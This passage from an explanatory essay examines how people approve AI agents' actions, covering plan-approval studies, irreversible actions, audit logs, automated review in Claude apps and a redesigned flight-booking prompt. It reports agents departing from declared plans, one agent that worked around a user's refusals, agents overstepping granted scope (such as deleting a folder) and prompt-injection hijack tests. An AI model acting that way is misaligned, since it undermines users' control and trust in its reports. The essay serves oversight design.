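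But people also approve bad plans that look sensible. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, including card payments and flight bookings. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could supervise each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. Neither kind of involvement made people better at telling when to trust the assistant. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple of those plans needed changes. On one task, people who edited a good plan tended to make it worse.

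Even when the plan got the highest quality rating, the assistant produced the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases. On one travel task the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it worked from its own plan without supervision, and 23% of the time when people supervised the steps. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but the experiment still shows that approving a plan is different from approving its results.

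An agent may also depart from the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models, which wrote a plan and then carried out the task without being forced to follow it. On three sets of tasks, the agents completed their declared steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On a fourth set, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents were least likely to follow long plans. One model followed 73% of its shortest plans for using websites, but 6% of those with more than ten steps.

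The results mean that a user who approves a plan can't assume it describes what will happen. They don't mean that agents did things their users had forbidden, since changing the order of steps is often harmless and an agent that finds a flight sold out should change its plan. For the approval to cover later actions, the software has to compare each one with the plan and ask the user again if the agent is about to do something importantly different.

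When an agent should ask for approval is a separate question. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end, when one early mistake might force them to start again.

### Keeping prompts for what can't be undone

One way to choose those points is to ask before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, and that irreversible actions require a stronger warning or a second confirmation. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards.

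Reversibility can't be the only test. When an agent reads a private message, nothing on the computer changes, but if the contents reach the agent's maker or an attacker, nobody can undo the disclosure. An agent can also do a lot of damage through small steps that each seem acceptable. Ten $40 purchases cost as much as one $400 purchase, so a limit on each purchase needs a limit on the total as well.

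Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, combine these ideas in what they call a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that someone has authorized in advance. In their example, an employee's meeting moves and an agent has to rebook the trip. The agent can reserve a fare and draft a message on its own if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must ask about an international flight or a larger increase, and it always needs approval to buy the ticket. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, but it would remove most prompts while keeping the most important one, before the purchase.

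A refusal needs a clear scope too. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several of an agent's requests were refused, it stopped asking and carried on another way. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. With only a "Deny" button, a user can't specify whether they mean "don't open my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

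### A record of what the user saw

A log entry that reads "prompt 41 approved" records little about what the user agreed to. FBT Gibbons already advises companies to record the user's instructions and the seller's terms. A better log would also keep the screen as the user saw it and note whether the user opened any details. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted lasting records of what their agents do.

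The record should come from software that observes the agent's actual commands, because an agent that misdescribes an action to the user may also misdescribe it in the log. Hossain and colleagues also tie each approval to the exact details on the screen. If the recipient or amount changes afterwards, the software has to check again.

Past approvals are a poor basis for new permissions, however good the record. Some systems learn from a user's decisions and then answer similar prompts automatically. Salerno and colleagues object that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. In the travel case, such a system could take 40 unexamined approvals as evidence that the user is happy to approve bookings.

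### Replacing the click with automated review

If people catch so little, a company could stop asking them to approve actions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make automated review the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The reviewing model blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

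The evidence that automated review prevents harm is fairly good. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did, although the programmer Simon Willison points out that it would still have let 11% through. In other tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded under automated review. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without the reviewer, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

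An action can be safe even if the user never agreed to it. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions and marked 291 points at which an agent went beyond what its user had previously allowed. Their own system, ConLeash, caught 278 of them, while Anthropic's reviewer let 285 through, including the deletion of a folder in a project the user hadn't opened to the agent. Li and colleagues marked these points using ConLeash's definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash, and the users might have welcomed many of the actions. They also accept that Anthropic designed its reviewer for a different purpose, to judge whether an action is dangerous in itself.

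When the user doesn't click to approve an individual action, its authorization has to come from what the user said earlier. "Book me a Friday flight for under $500" authorizes a $480 booking without any further prompt, but "Show me some Friday flights" doesn't, even if the reviewer correctly decides that the booking is harmless. The reviewer can help by comparing an action with the user's instructions. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the reviewer stopped Claude from granting full administrative control. But the reviewer's approval can't add to what the user delegated, because the user hasn't authorized it to agree to anything new.

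People may accept automated review itself with a routine click. When Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, people who had never chosen a setting got a notice in the program, and their new sessions then started with automated review. Someone who dismissed that notice unread hardly decided to give up approving actions. The lack of a real decision matters less if the reviewer only enforces limits the user has set, and more if it has to infer what the user wanted.

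Sending doubtful cases back to people can waste the reviewer's work. In a third group of Yan's experiment, an AI model flagged all seven overreaching actions and asked users about them, and the users approved 46%. Yet blocking everything the model flagged would also have stopped three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. A better approach is to block what the user has clearly ruled out, allow what they have clearly requested, and ask only about the rest.

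### Prompt 41, redesigned

In the travel case, the program could begin by asking for the limits of the trip. Suppose the user specifies a Friday flight, a total cost of at most $500 and no subscriptions. The program can then search, compare fares and fill in forms without asking for approval, provided it sends personal details only to the airline it is booking with. That removes the 40 harmless prompts. At 16 seconds each, the time people spent on the conventional prompt in the ledger experiment, all 41 prompts would have taken about 11 minutes.

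The first prompt the user sees is then the one for the booking.

| On the screen | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "You asked for: Friday flight, up to $500, no subscriptions" | The user can compare the purchase with their own instructions |
| The airline, times, passenger's name and "$480 total" | The approval covers this exact purchase |
| "No refund if you cancel" | The fare condition is visible without opening a link |
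| "Membership, $90 a year: not included" | The user learns of the offer and doesn't have to refuse it |
| Two buttons, "Pay $480" and "Don't book" | The button names what it does |

The program leaves out the membership because the user has already ruled out subscriptions. If the seller offers the flight only with the membership, the program should look for another fare. If there isn't one, it should explain the problem on a screen that looks different from this one, since people are more likely to click through a message that resembles others they have dismissed.

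After the click, the software compares the airline's final checkout page with the approved screen. The user agreed to pay $480, so if the price has risen to $495, the approval no longer applies, even though $495 is within the limit. If the page has a ticked box for the membership, the software unticks it or stops. It saves the approved screen, the airline's terms and the final order together in the log.

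Nobody has tested this version, and some users would still press "Pay $480" within a second. They would get a flight on the day they asked for, at a price below their limit, without a membership. The fare condition could still surprise them, but it would have been displayed right above the button.
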